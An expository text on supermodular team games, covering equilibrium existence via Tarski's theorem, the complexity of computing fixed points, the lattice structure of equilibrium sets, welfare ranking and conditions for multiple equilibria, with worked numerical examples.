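Suppose each member chooses an effort between 0 and 1, payoffs have increasing differences, and each payoff is upper semicontinuous (a weaker form of continuity, explained below) in the member's own effort. Then the team has a pure equilibrium, and its equilibria include a lowest and a highest.

To prove this, let B(e) be the profile in which every member plays the largest best reply to the profile e. By Topkis's theorem, B is increasing. By Tarski's theorem, it therefore has a highest fixed point, which is an equilibrium because every effort in it is a best reply to the others. This fixed point is also at least as high as every other equilibrium. In any equilibrium e′, each effort is at most the largest best reply, so B(e′) ≥ e′, and the highest fixed point is an upper bound on all profiles with this property. The same argument with the smallest best replies gives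 the lowest equilibrium.

Compactness and upper semicontinuity ensure that best replies exist. A payoff is upper semicontinuous if its value at any effort is at least as high as the limit of its values at nearby efforts. Suppose a member dislikes effort but receives a large bonus for an effort of at least 0.5. The payoff jumps up at 0.5, and 0.5 is the best choice. If the bonus instead requires more than 0.5, the member has no best reply, because for any effort above 0.5, a slightly lower one still earns the bonus.

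Increasing differences then makes the best replies rise. Yu (2024), in *Existence and Structure of Nash Equilibria for Supermodular Games*, proves these two parts in separate lemmas and does not assume that payoffs are continuous in the other players' strategies. Yu also lets a player's feasible strategies depend on the other players' choices, as long as the feasible profiles form a compact lattice with the usual joins and meets. For instance, a tester may be unable to test more than a developer has built, so e₂ ≤ e₁. If two profiles satisfy this constraint, so do their join and meet.

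With abstract strategy sets, supermodularity can also help ensure that a best reply exists. Milgrom and Roberts give an example, suggested by Michihiro Kandori, in which a player can choose (0, 0), (1, 1) or any pair of positive numbers that add up to 1. No two of the pairs that add up to 1 are comparable, so continuity with respect to the order places no restriction on the payoff. The payoff x₁ − x₂ can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, so there is no best choice. Milgrom and Roberts prove that a best choice always exists if the payoff is supermodular and satisfies their version of upper semicontinuity.

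The argument does not require convexity, so members may choose between no shift, a half shift and a full shift, and their payoffs may have any number of peaks.

### Start-up costs

Peaks of this kind arise naturally when a member has to travel to a site or read unfamiliar code before doing anything useful. Let two members split an output of 1.2·e₁·e₂ equally. Each also earns 0.2 per unit of own effort from outside the team's output and pays an effort cost of ½eᵢ², plus a fixed cost of 0.08 for doing any work at all. Member i's payoff is 0 for no effort, and for positive effort it is

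0.6·e₁·e₂ + 0.2·eᵢ − ½·eᵢ² − 0.08.

A member who works does best with effort m = 0.2 + 0.6eⱼ, which gives a payoff of ½m² − 0.08. Working is therefore worthwhile if m is at least 0.4, which requires the partner's effort eⱼ to be at least ⅓.

| Partner's effort | Best reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 |
| ⅓ | 0 or 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.8 |

The classical theorem does not apply because the payoff is neither continuous nor quasi-concave. The fixed cost makes it discontinuous at zero effort. When the partner's effort is 0.5, the payoff is 0 at no effort, falls to −0.035 at an effort of 0.1 and rises to 0.045 at an effort of 0.5. When the partner's effort is ⅓, efforts of 0 and 0.4 are equally good, but their average, 0.2, gives a lower payoff of −0.02.

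Spreading the fixed cost evenly over the first 0.01 of effort would make the payoff continuous. Glicksberg's theorem would then guarantee an equilibrium, though possibly only a mixed one. The theorem for pure equilibria still wouldn't apply, because the payoff would fall and then rise.

The order-theoretic argument works with either version of the cost. The private cost drops out of the cross-derivative, as before, leaving 0.6 from each member's half of the output, 0.6·e₁·e₂. The payoff is also upper semicontinuous, because it is 0 at zero effort and falls to about −0.08 just above zero. The best reply jumps, but only upward. The team has two equilibria, one with both members idle and the other with both working at 0.5.

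### Iteration from the lowest and highest profiles

Milgrom and Roberts's proof also provides a way to find the lowest and highest equilibria. Everyone starts at zero effort, and in each round every member switches to their smallest best reply to the previous round's efforts. Nobody can go below zero in the first round, and best replies rise with the others' efforts, so efforts never fall from one round to the next. They have an upper limit, so they converge. If payoffs are continuous, the limit is an equilibrium, because a change that improved on it would also have improved on a best reply late in the sequence, which is impossible. It is the lowest equilibrium because the sequence starts at or below every equilibrium and can never pass one. Starting from full effort and using the largest best replies leads down to the highest equilibrium in the same way.

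In the team with start-up costs, zero effort is an equilibrium, so the upward sequence stays at 0. The downward sequence from full effort is 1, 0.8, 0.68, 0.608 and so on, and its distance to 0.5 shrinks by 40 per cent at each step. In the earlier team with equilibria at 0.01, 0.16 and 1, the upward sequence begins 0, 0.0064, 0.0086, 0.0095 and converges to 0.01, while the downward sequence stays at 1, so neither reaches the equilibrium at 0.16.

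From other starting points, the members may never settle. Olszewski (2021), in *On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices*, considers two members who produce min(e₁, e₂) and pay a constant cost per unit of effort between 0 and 1. Each member's best reply is to match the other. If they start at 0.3 and 0.7 and both reply at once, they swap efforts forever. Olszewski shows how to find two equilibria that bound such a path in the long run when best replies are continuous. Here, both members choose 0.3 in one equilibrium and 0.7 in the other, a narrower range than the extremal equilibria at 0 and 1.

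Iteration can also converge to a point that is not an equilibrium if payoffs jump as the others' efforts change. Suppose that each member's best reply is halfway between the partner's effort and ½ if the partner works less than ½, and full effort (1) otherwise. The payoff −(eᵢ − r(eⱼ))², where r(eⱼ) is this best reply, has increasing differences. From zero, the efforts rise to 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and on towards ½. But the best reply to ½ is 1, so ½ is not an equilibrium, and iteration has to start again from there. Tarski's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium, which here has both members at full effort.

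### How hard is it to compute an equilibrium?

Iteration can be slow when effort has many possible levels. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2020) studies games with d effort variables in total, each with N levels. Every step of the upward iteration raises at least one effort by at least one level, so the iteration takes at most (N − 1)·d steps. For five members with 100 levels each, that is at most 495 steps. With a million levels each, it could take almost five million, even though each effort can be written in about 20 binary digits.

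Two members with one effort each can find an equilibrium much faster by binary search. They pick a middle level for member 2, find member 1's best reply to it, and then find member 2's best reply to that. If the result is the level they started with, they have an equilibrium. If it is higher, Tarski's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in the upper half, and if it is lower, in the lower half. Each round halves the range to search, so a million levels require about 20 rounds. For n members with one effort each and N levels per effort, nested binary searches take on the order of (log N)ⁿ⁻¹ steps.

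When efforts are continuous, the same methods find an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by changing their own effort. The number of effort levels required is proportional to 1/ε and to the maximum rate at which payoffs change with effort.

Finding a particular equilibrium can be much harder than finding any equilibrium. Etessami and colleagues prove that finding the lowest or highest one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. They take a logical formula with n true-or-false variables and number the possible assignments from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. They define f(x) as x if assignment x makes the formula true and x + 1 otherwise, and set f(2ⁿ) = 2ⁿ. This function is increasing, and its lowest fixed point is below 2ⁿ exactly when some assignment makes the formula true.

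Etessami and colleagues turn any increasing function f into a two-player game. Player 1 earns most by copying player 2's strategy, and player 2 earns most by choosing f of player 1's strategy. In equilibrium, both choose the same strategy, which is a fixed point of f. Finding some pure equilibrium of a supermodular game is therefore essentially as hard as finding some fixed point of an increasing function on a grid. They also show that this problem reduces to finding a fixed point of a continuous function, as in Brouwer's theorem, which underlies the classical existence results.

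Much of the later work counts only an algorithm's queries, meaning the values of an unknown increasing function it must look up, and ignores any calculation in between. Etessami and colleagues proved that two dimensions require on the order of (log N)² queries, which matched nested binary search, a method that uses on the order of (log N)ᵈ queries in d dimensions. According to *The Mystery Deepens* (2026), this suggested that nested search might be the best possible method in every fixed dimension, until Fearnley, Pálvölgyi and Savani found a method that needs only (log N)² queries in three dimensions.

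Chen, Li and colleagues settled much of the question in *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries* (October 2026). For d ≥ 3, they gave an algorithm that needs at most on the order of 5ᵈ·(log N)^⌈log₂ d⌉ queries, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In eight dimensions, the exponent of log N is 3, compared with 8 for nested search, although the bound also includes a factor of 5⁸, or about 390,000. They also proved that this exponent must grow at least in proportion to log d, so no algorithm can keep the number of queries polynomial in d and log N, even when the fixed point is guaranteed to be unique.

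This left open whether an algorithm could do better by examining the formula for the function. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues showed in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (November 2026) that this is unlikely. If any of several assumptions used in cryptography holds, no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Under the strongest of these assumptions, the time needed for a problem of size M grows roughly like M^(log M), which is faster than any polynomial but much slower than an exponential. Their construction always produces an increasing function, so the difficulty lies in finding a fixed point rather than in detecting that the function sometimes falls.

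These limits matter for games with many effort variables and very fine scales. For a small team with a hundred levels of effort, iteration is enough to find an equilibrium. The two-player games in the equivalence proof also reward one player for copying and the other for following an arbitrary increasing function, so the hardness results alone do not show how hard the problem is for teams that share one output in fixed proportions.

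## What shape does the set of equilibria take?

Topkis's theorem of 1979 shows that the set of equilibria has a lowest and a highest member. The equilibria can all be ranked from lowest to highest, as in the team with equilibria at 0.01, 0.16 and 1. Larger teams can also have two equilibria in between that can't be ranked against each other, because some members work harder in the first and others in the second.

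### A complete lattice

Vives found in 1990 that, depending on the assumptions, the structure of the set of equilibria ranges from having a lowest and a highest element to being a complete lattice. In a complete lattice, any two equilibria have a join, which is the lowest equilibrium at least as high as both, and a meet, which is the highest equilibrium no higher than either.

When every member always has exactly one best reply, this follows from Tarski's theorem. Let B(e) be the profile of best replies to e. Take any collection of equilibria, and let s be the lowest profile that is at least as high as all of them. The profile s need not be an equilibrium.

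1. Every equilibrium e in the collection satisfies e ≤ s, so B(s) ≥ B(e) = e. Since B(s) is at least as high as every equilibrium in the collection, B(s) ≥ s.
2. If x ≥ s, then B(x) ≥ B(s) ≥ s. Best replies therefore never lead out of the set of profiles between s and full effort.
3. That set is itself a complete lattice, so B has a lowest fixed point in it. This is the lowest equilibrium that is at least as high as the whole collection.

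The mirror image of the argument gives the highest equilibrium below the collection.

The argument is harder when members have several best replies, because an equilibrium may use one that is neither the smallest nor the largest. Zhou (1994), in *The set of Nash equilibria of a supermodular game*, extended Tarski's theorem to maps that assign a set of replies to each profile, and concluded that the equilibria of a supermodular game always form a complete lattice. The three steps above still work if each member uses the smallest best reply that is at least as high as their effort in s. This reply exists and never falls as the others work harder, provided each set of best replies contains the least upper bound and the greatest lower bound of each of its subsets.

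Zhou's proof of that last property contained a mistake, which Yu found and repaired in 2024. Zhou had assumed that every compact subset of a complete lattice is closed in the topology generated by the order. Yu's counterexample is an infinite collection of strategies, no two of them comparable, with one strategy added below them all and one above them all. Removing one of the incomparable strategies leaves a set that is compact but not closed, although it still contains the bounds of all its subsets. Yu's repair uses a theorem that Topkis had stated without a published proof: a sublattice (a subset that contains the join and meet of any two of its elements) contains the bounds of all its subsets exactly when it is compact. The proof therefore doesn't need the sets to be closed, and Zhou's conclusion stands. The mistake never affected teams whose members choose efforts between 0 and 1, because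 compact sets of numbers are closed.

*Nash equilibria of quasisupermodular games* (Yu, 2024) replaces the topological assumptions with a condition on order alone, and requires only the ordinal versions of supermodularity and increasing differences. The order condition holds automatically if every member chooses from a finite list of efforts. Yu's version also covers teams in which one member's effort limits another's, like the developer and tester described earlier.

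Some condition of this kind is necessary. In one of Yu's examples, one player's payoff is 1 for any positive effort and 0 for none, so every positive effort is a best reply. The other player always does best at the maximum. The game has a highest equilibrium but no lowest one, because the first player can halve any positive effort and still get the same payoff.

Complementarity allows several equilibria to form a lattice. According to *On the (Non-)Lattice Structure of the Equilibrium Set*, the equilibria of a game with strategic substitutes form a complete lattice only if there is just one equilibrium.

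### Why the maximum of two equilibria may not be an equilibrium

The join of two equilibria within the set of equilibria can be higher than their componentwise maximum, the profile in which each member makes the larger of their two efforts. The join and the maximum can differ only if the equilibria are not comparable, which requires at least four members if each chooses a single effort level and has a unique, increasing best reply. Suppose that only one member worked harder in equilibrium x than in equilibrium y. Everybody else would work no harder in x, so that member's best reply would be no higher in x, which is a contradiction. At least two members must therefore work harder in x and, by the same argument, at least two others must work harder in y.

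Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, gives an example with six people in a network. Person 2 is linked to 3, 4 and 6, person 4 is also linked to 5, and person 6 is also linked to 1. Each person chooses one of two actions, which we call working and idling, and uses it with all their partners. For each link, both people receive 0.6 if both work, 0.4 if both idle, and nothing if their actions differ. Neary ranks the action we call working as the lower one, and in that order the componentwise minimum of two equilibria need not be an equilibrium. We rank working higher, so the same example shows this for the maximum instead.

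Working is then the better choice if more than 40 per cent of a person's partners work. Persons 1, 3 and 5 each have one partner and copy that partner. Persons 4 and 6 work if at least one of their two partners works, and person 2 works if at least two of three do.

If person 2 works, then 3, 4 and 6 do too, and so do 1 and 5. If person 2 idles, so does 3, but 1 and 6 can keep each other working, and so can 4 and 5. Both pairs cannot work while person 2 idles, because 2 would then have two working partners. This leaves four equilibria:

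- nobody works,
- only 1 and 6 work,
- only 4 and 5 work,
- everybody works.

The second and third equilibria are not comparable. In their componentwise maximum, people 1, 4, 5 and 6 work. This is not an equilibrium, because person 2 now has two working partners and wants to work too, after which person 3 does as well. The join of the two equilibria is therefore the one in which everybody works. Their componentwise minimum, in which nobody works, happens to be an equilibrium.

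Neary turns this chain of reactions into a general construction. In "contagion up", people change their actions one at a time, and only if their best reply is higher than their current action, until nobody wants to move up. "Contagion down" allows only downward changes. The order in which people move does not affect where either process ends. Contagion up from the componentwise maximum of two equilibria leads to their join, and contagion down from the componentwise minimum leads to their meet.

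The first claim is true because everyone who works in the maximum also works in at least one of the two equilibria, where the others work no harder than they do in the maximum. So nobody wants to stop working at first. Each person who joins in makes working more attractive to the rest, so nobody wants to stop later, and the process can end only at an equilibrium. That equilibrium is the lowest one above the original two, because any equilibrium above both is at least as high as their maximum, and contagion that starts no higher than an equilibrium never rises past it.

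### The equilibrium envelope

Running one of these processes alone from an arbitrary profile may not reach an equilibrium, but Neary proves that running both, one after the other, always does. Contagion down followed by contagion up leads to the lowest equilibrium that the team could reach from that profile if members revised their actions one at a time, in any order. Contagion up followed by contagion down leads to the highest such equilibrium. These two equilibria and any between them form what Neary calls the equilibrium envelope of the starting profile. When each of n people has two actions, finding either the lowest or the highest equilibrium in the envelope takes at most 2n changes of action.

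Suppose that persons 1 and 3 start out working and the others don't. Neither 1 nor 3 has a working partner, so if downward changes come first, both stop, and nobody then wants to start. If upward changes come first, 6 joins 1, then 2 joins because 3 and 6 are working, and 4 and 5 follow. The envelope therefore runs from the equilibrium in which nobody works to the one in which everybody does, and contains all four equilibria.

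The team can reach only three of them. If 3 stops and then 6 starts, the team reaches the equilibrium with 1 and 6 working. It can never reach the equilibrium with only 4 and 5 working, because both are idle at the start and 4 will not begin before 2 does. 2 will not begin until both 3 and 6 are working, and once it has begun, 2, 3 and 6 keep one another working for good.

The envelope can shrink as people revise their actions but never grows, even if several move at once. In the example, if 3 stops first, the highest reachable equilibrium falls from everybody working to only 1 and 6 working. If 6 starts first, the lowest reachable equilibrium rises from nobody working to only 1 and 6 working. If 1 stops first, the only reachable equilibrium is the one in which nobody works.

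Neary proves these results for games in which each player has two actions and always has a single best reply. All but one are known to extend to games with more than two levels of effort, one of them with a minor qualification. The remaining result is that, for any two comparable equilibria, some starting profile has exactly the equilibria from one to the other as its envelope. Whether this holds with more than two levels is an open question.

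### Teams of identical members

The people in Neary's network hold different positions. If a team's members are interchangeable, each chooses a single effort level, and best replies are single-valued and increasing, then every equilibrium is symmetric, meaning that all members make the same effort.

The earlier argument for two members extends to any number. Suppose that member i works harder than member j in some equilibrium. Interchangeable members have the same best-reply function r, and the two face the same efforts from everybody else. Write "rest" for those efforts. Then

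eᵢ = r(eⱼ, rest) and eⱼ = r(eᵢ, rest).

Since eᵢ is larger than eⱼ and r is increasing, r(eᵢ, rest) is at least r(eⱼ, rest). So eⱼ is at least eᵢ, which contradicts the assumption.

When all of a team's equilibria are symmetric, they can always be ranked from lowest to highest effort, because for any two of them, every member works harder in one than in the other. They are also easy to find by solving a single equation in one unknown, e = r(e, …, e), where e is the common effort and r is a member's best response to the others' efforts.

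With several tasks, identical members can specialise. Suppose that each of two members chooses an amount of design, xᵢ, and of testing, yᵢ, and that each member's design is useful only with the other's testing. Let member 1's payoff be

x₁·y₂ + y₁·x₂ − ½x₁² − ½y₁²,

and let member 2's have the same form. The game is supermodular, and each member's only best reply is to match the partner's testing with design and the partner's design with testing. In one equilibrium member 1 only designs and member 2 only tests, both at full capacity, and in another they swap roles.

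The lowest and highest equilibria are symmetric even then. Vives and Vravosinos note that this is true of every symmetric supermodular game. Swapping two members' roles in the highest equilibrium gives another equilibrium, in which neither member's effort can be higher than before. Since the swap only exchanges their efforts, the two efforts must be equal. In the design and testing example, both members do everything in the highest equilibrium, for a payoff of 1 each, compared with ½ each when they specialise.

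### When higher equilibria are better for everyone

If a team has positive spillovers, every member is at least as well off in a higher equilibrium as in a lower one. The proof takes two steps. Let e be the lower equilibrium and e′ the higher one, and write e₋ᵢ and e′₋ᵢ for the efforts of everyone except member i. Then

uᵢ(e′ᵢ, e′₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(eᵢ, e′₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(eᵢ, e₋ᵢ).

The first inequality holds because e′ᵢ is a best reply to e′₋ᵢ. The second holds because the others work at least as hard in e′, which benefits member i. Every equilibrium lies between the lowest and the highest, so the highest is the best for every member and the lowest is the worst.

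In the team with three equilibria, the payoffs are about 0.0002, 0.011 and 0.707. We can split the move from the middle equilibrium to the highest into the same two steps. If the partner raises their effort from 0.16 to 1 while the member stays at 0.16, the member's payoff rises from 0.011 to about 0.145. The member's own increase to full effort then raises it to about 0.707.

*Games of Strategic Complementarities* (Vives, 2007) describes traders who search for partners. A trader with effort a receives θ·a·g(ā) − C(a), where ā is the average effort, g is an increasing function, θ is a positive constant and C is the cost of effort. If C(a) = ½a², the best reply is θ·g(ā). When g is S-shaped, the game can have three equilibria, and all traders prefer those with more effort. Each trader's equilibrium payoff is ½a², so an equilibrium with twice the effort gives everyone four times the payoff.

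Complementarity alone does not produce this ranking. In Neary's network, an idle person loses 0.4 when an idle partner starts to work. Moving from the equilibrium in which nobody works to the higher one in which persons 1 and 6 work raises person 1's payoff from 0.4 to 0.6, but lowers person 6's from 0.8 to 0.6 and person 2's from 1.2 to 0.8. If spillovers are negative throughout, as in an arms race, the second inequality reverses and the lowest equilibrium is best for everyone.

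Equilibria that are not comparable may be unranked even with positive spillovers. If two pairs of colleagues work on unrelated projects, each pair may either do well or be stuck at low effort. There are then two equilibria in which exactly one pair does well, and the members disagree about which is better.

### Even the best equilibrium can fall short

The highest equilibrium is the best of the equilibria, but the team may have much better profiles that are not equilibria. Suppose that two members produce 2√(e₁·e₂) and share it equally, and that each pays an effort cost of ½eᵢ². Each payoff is

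√(e₁·e₂) − ½eᵢ².

If the partner works, setting the derivative of member i's payoff with respect to eᵢ to zero gives ½√(eⱼ/eᵢ) = eᵢ, so the best reply is (eⱼ/4)^(1/3). The formula also holds if the partner does nothing, because effort then produces nothing and the best reply is 0. In a symmetric equilibrium e³ = e/4, so e is either 0 or ½. There are no other equilibria, because the members are identical and the best reply is single-valued and increasing.

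To find the efforts that are jointly best, note that √(e₁·e₂) is never more than the average of e₁ and e₂. The sum of the two payoffs is therefore at most

(e₁ − ½e₁²) + (e₂ − ½e₂²),

which is largest when both efforts are 1. At that point the two sides are equal, so full effort by both is jointly best.

| Both members' effort | Payoff to each | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes |
| ½ | 0.375 | yes |
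| 1 | 0.5 | no |

If both members promised full effort, each would want to break the promise. The best reply to an effort of 1 is an effort of about 0.63, which raises the member's payoff from 0.5 to about 0.595 and cuts the partner's to about 0.294.

At the equilibrium with efforts of ½, a small increase in one member's effort has, per unit of effort, a cost of ½ and adds 1 to output, but the member receives only half of the added output, as in the free-riding example. More generally, an equilibrium of a smooth game with positive spillovers is inefficient if some member could put in a little more effort, is indifferent at the margin to doing so, and would help someone else by working harder. In the team with three equilibria, the highest one avoids this inefficiency only because both members are already working at full capacity, which is also the joint optimum.

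No other division of the output would solve the problem, by Holmstrom's 1982 theorem on teams that share all their output. With fixed shares, when both members work at 1, the marginal benefit of effort to member i is θᵢ and the marginal cost is 1. Each member would therefore need a share of 1, but the two shares add up to only 1.

Stronger complementarity does not help, as long as output is smooth. Replace √(e₁·e₂) with any other average from the constant-elasticity family,

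((e₁^ρ + e₂^ρ)/2)^(1/ρ), with ρ no greater than 1.

If both members start at the same effort and each adds one unit, the average rises by one unit, and each member accounts for half of the rise. The private return to effort at equal efforts is therefore ½ for any ρ, and the equilibrium with positive effort stays at ½.

Only the weakest-link limit is different. If each payoff is min(e₁, e₂) − ½eᵢ², the best reply to any partner effort from 0 to 1 is to match it. Every common effort in that range is therefore an equilibrium, including the joint optimum of 1. Holmstrom's argument does not apply because it relies on smooth output, and here output has a kink where the two efforts are equal. A member who does slightly less than the partner loses a full unit of their share of output for each unit of effort withheld, rather than half a unit, because the partner's extra effort becomes useless.

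With smooth output, an outsider can restore efficient incentives by taking the output, paying each member the output's full value, 2√(e₁·e₂), and charging each a fixed fee of 1. Each member's best reply becomes eⱼ^(1/3), and full effort by both is an equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the outsider breaks even, receiving an output of 2 and fees of 2 and paying out 4, and each member gets the efficient payoff of ½. But doing nothing is still the best reply to a partner who does nothing, so the team can also end up in the equilibrium without effort, where each member now loses the fee.

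## When does complementarity guarantee more than one equilibrium?

Complementarity on its own does not guarantee a second equilibrium. Take the team with equilibria at 0.01, 0.16 and 1, drop the bonus for own effort and multiply output by 0.4. Member i's payoff is then

0.4·e₁·e₂ − (1/3)·eᵢ^(3/2).

The cross-derivative is 0.4 at every profile, so the efforts are still complements. If the partner's effort is e, the best reply eᵢ solves ½√eᵢ = 0.4e, so eᵢ = 0.64e². This rises with e but is lower than e unless both are zero. The reply to full effort is 0.64, the reply to 0.64 is about 0.26, and the reply to 0.26 is about 0.04. Zero effort by both is the only equilibrium, although each member would get about 0.067 if both worked at full capacity.

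More generally, suppose that each member receives k·e₁·e₂ and pays the same cost. The best reply is min{1, 4k²e²}, and the number of equilibria depends on k:

| k | Both members' effort in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| less than ½ | 0 |
| ½ | 0 or 1 |
| more than ½ | 0, 1/(4k²) or 1 |

The efforts are complements in all three rows. Whether they produce more than one equilibrium depends on how strong the complementarity is compared with the rise in the marginal cost of effort.

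### How steep must best replies be?

Cooper and John worked out how strong complementarity must be to guarantee more than one equilibrium when the players are identical and payoffs are smooth. In their model, each player chooses one number, and the marginal payoff to a player's own action falls as that action rises. If all the others choose e, a player's best reply is r(e). A symmetric equilibrium is a point where the graph of r meets the diagonal, r(e) = e.

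Several symmetric equilibria require the best reply r to slope upward somewhere, because a function that never rises can meet the diagonal only once. The slope must also be at least 1 somewhere, because if a and b are two different equilibria, then r(b) − r(a) = b − a, so the average slope of r between them is 1.

A best-reply slope of at least 1 somewhere still does not guarantee more than one equilibrium. In the team with the payoff 0.4·e₁·e₂, the slope is 1.28e, which exceeds 1 when the partner's effort is above about 0.78. But by then the best reply is so far below the diagonal that it stays below it up to the maximum effort.

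If r has a slope above 1 at an equilibrium between zero and full effort, the team has at least three equilibria. r is below the diagonal just to the left of that equilibrium and above the diagonal just to the right. Since r cannot be negative at zero effort or exceed 1 at full effort, it has to meet the diagonal again on each side. In the original example, the slopes at the equilibria 0.01, 0.16 and 1 are 0.4, 1.6 and 0, so the slope at 0.16 alone implies that there are at least two other equilibria.

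The slope is at least 1 if a member's marginal payoff does not fall when all members, including that one, raise their effort together. For a team with fixed shares, this means the member's marginal return from output must rise at least as fast as their marginal cost of effort.

Suppose two members each choose an effort eᵢ between 0 and 1, equally split an output of a·S², where S is their total effort, and each incur disutility ½eᵢ². Returns to total effort are increasing, so the efforts are complements for any positive a. The best reply solves a·(eᵢ + eⱼ) = eᵢ. When a = 0.4, it is two thirds of the partner's effort, so zero effort by both is the only equilibrium. Raising a to 0.75 makes the best reply three times the partner's effort, capped at 1, so full effort by both is also an equilibrium.

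Cooper and John conclude that a production team is more likely to have several equilibria if inputs are highly complementary, if production is not very concave in a member's own effort, and if utility is not very concave in consumption or effort.

The slope of r measures how much a member responds when all the others change their effort together. In a team of n, the response to one colleague is only 1/(n − 1) of this. In a team of eleven, for example, the slope is 1 if each member raises their effort by 0.1 for every extra unit from a single colleague. A large team can therefore have several equilibria even if its members respond only weakly to each colleague.

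The slope conditions assume smooth best replies. In the team with start-up costs, the slope is never above 0.6, but the team still has equilibria at 0 and 0.5 because the best reply jumps by 0.4 when the partner's effort reaches ⅓. The average-slope argument still works if we count the jump as part of the rise. Between the two equilibria, the best reply rises by 0.5, of which 0.4 comes from the jump and 0.1 from the gradual rise after it.

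These results concern only symmetric equilibria, but Vives and Vravosinos point out that a symmetric supermodular game has a single equilibrium exactly when it has a single symmetric one, because its lowest and highest equilibria are both symmetric.

### A test for teams whose members differ

Cooper (1999), in *A Framework for Analysis*, judged that the Cooper and John model fitted almost all macroeconomic applications of coordination games at the time. The model usually doesn't fit a team whose members have different jobs, costs or shares. A more general test follows from the fixed-point theorem in Tarski (1955), *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*.

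A supermodular team game has several equilibria exactly when there are two effort profiles y and z such that

1. the smallest best replies to y are at or below y,
2. the largest best replies to z are at or above z,
3. z is not at or below y.

This holds because the theorem identifies the lowest and highest equilibria as well as proving that they exist. The lowest equilibrium is the greatest lower bound of all profiles that satisfy the first condition, so it is at or below y. The highest is the least upper bound of all profiles that satisfy the second, so it is at or above z. If the team had only one equilibrium, e, then z ≤ e ≤ y, which the third condition rules out. Conversely, if a team has several equilibria, the lowest can serve as y and the highest as z.

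An easier version of the test does not require finding best replies. It is enough to find a profile y at which nobody gains by working more and a profile z at which nobody gains by working less, as long as z is not at or below y. Since no member gains by working less than in z, each member's largest best reply to z is at least their effort in z. Similarly, each member's smallest best reply to y is at most their effort in y. Any equilibrium passes both checks, so this version detects several equilibria in exactly the same cases as the original.

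Suppose that, in the team with three equilibria, member 2's share of output falls from a half to a quarter, with the rest going to someone outside the team. Member 1's best reply is still min{1, (0.08 + 2e₂)²}, but member 2's is now min{1, (0.08 + e₁)²}. Finding the equilibria below full effort means solving an equation of the fourth degree. The test needs only four values:

| Profile | Member 1's best reply | Member 2's best reply |
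|---|---|---|
| y = (0.1, 0.1) | 0.078 | 0.032 |
| z = (0.6, 0.4) | 0.774 | 0.462 |

Both replies to y are below y, and both replies to z are above z. The team therefore has an equilibrium in which neither member works more than 0.1, and another in which member 1 works at least 0.6 and member 2 at least 0.4.

The third condition does not require z to be higher than y. In the example of the two pairs of colleagues on unrelated projects, y could be the equilibrium in which only the first pair works hard, and z the one in which only the second pair does.

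One choice of y and z that passes the test is enough to guarantee more than one equilibrium, but a choice that fails doesn't show that the equilibrium is unique, because other profiles might pass. The test also doesn't determine how many equilibria there are. *Finding all equilibria in games of strategic complements* (Echenique, 2007) gives an algorithm that finds every pure equilibrium of a game with strategic complementarities.

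### Essential effort

A member's effort is essential if the team produces nothing without it, whatever the others do. Suppose that at least two members' efforts are essential, that members dislike effort, and that they earn only from output. Then zero effort by everyone is an equilibrium, because a member who works alone produces nothing while another essential member is idle. With only one essential member, zero effort may not be an equilibrium. For example, a programmer may be willing to work alone if the software will sell without a tester.

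Zero effort can therefore serve as y, and any other profile can serve as z if nobody gains by working less. A team with two or more essential members has several equilibria exactly when such a z exists.

For identical members who produce a product of powers, we can say when this happens. Let output be A·(e₁·e₂·…·eₙ)^α, let each member receive a share θ, and let the marginal cost of effort be c·e^(γ−1), where γ is larger than α so that each member's payoff has a single peak. When everyone works at e, nobody gains by working less if the marginal return to effort is at least its marginal cost:

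θAα·e^(nα−1) ≥ c·e^(γ−1), or equivalently θAα·e^(nα) ≥ c·e^γ.

If nα is less than γ, the inequality holds for every sufficiently small e. The team then has a second equilibrium no matter how unproductive the team is, although effort in that equilibrium may be tiny. If nα is greater than γ, the inequality is easiest to satisfy at full effort, so a second equilibrium exists only if θAα is at least c.

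The earlier square-root project has nα = 1 and γ = 2, so it would have an equilibrium with positive effort at any level of productivity. The team at the start of this section has nα = 2 and γ = 1.5, and fails the test at full effort because θAα = 0.4 is less than c = 0.5. A team can start with a small effort only if output initially rises faster than costs.

Outside rewards can remove the equilibrium at zero. In the original example with three equilibria, both efforts are essential, but the bonus makes a little work worthwhile even if the partner does none, so the lowest equilibrium is at 0.01 rather than 0.

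### Working or shirking

Many team models allow only two choices, to work or to shirk. Suppose a project with two members succeeds with probability 10 per cent if neither works, 30 per cent if one works and 80 per cent if both do. Each member receives a reward w if the project succeeds and incurs a cost c by working. Working raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points if the other member shirks and by 50 points if the other member works, so the efforts are complements.

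Both shirking is an equilibrium if 0.2w is no more than c, and both working is an equilibrium if 0.5w is at least c. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria when c/w is between 0.2 and 0.5. Below 0.2, only both working is an equilibrium, and above 0.5, only both shirking is. With a reward of 1,000 and a cost of 300, a member's expected payoffs are as follows:

| Member's choice | Colleague works | Colleague shirks |
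|---|---|---|
| Work | 500 | 0 |
| Shirk | 300 | 100 |

A member who expects the colleague to work loses 200 by shirking, and one who expects the colleague to shirk loses 100 by working. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to work and another for both to shirk. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each works with probability ⅓ and working and shirking have the same expected payoff, 166.67.

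If c/w is between 0.5 and 0.7, both members would be better off if both worked, but each would prefer to shirk if the other worked. At a cost of 600, for example, each member gets 200 if both work and 100 if both shirk, but a member who shirks while the other works gets 300. This is a free-riding problem, since the members have no better equilibrium to move to.

With n identical members, let pₖ be the probability of success when k of them work. The game is supermodular if each additional worker raises this probability by at least as much as the previous one. It then has several equilibria exactly when

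p₁ − p₀ ≤ c/w ≤ pₙ − pₙ₋₁.

The left side is what the first worker adds, and the right side is what the last one adds. If c/w is between the two, nobody working and everybody working are both equilibria. Outside this range, only one of them is, and it is the team's only equilibrium because the lowest and highest equilibria are symmetric.

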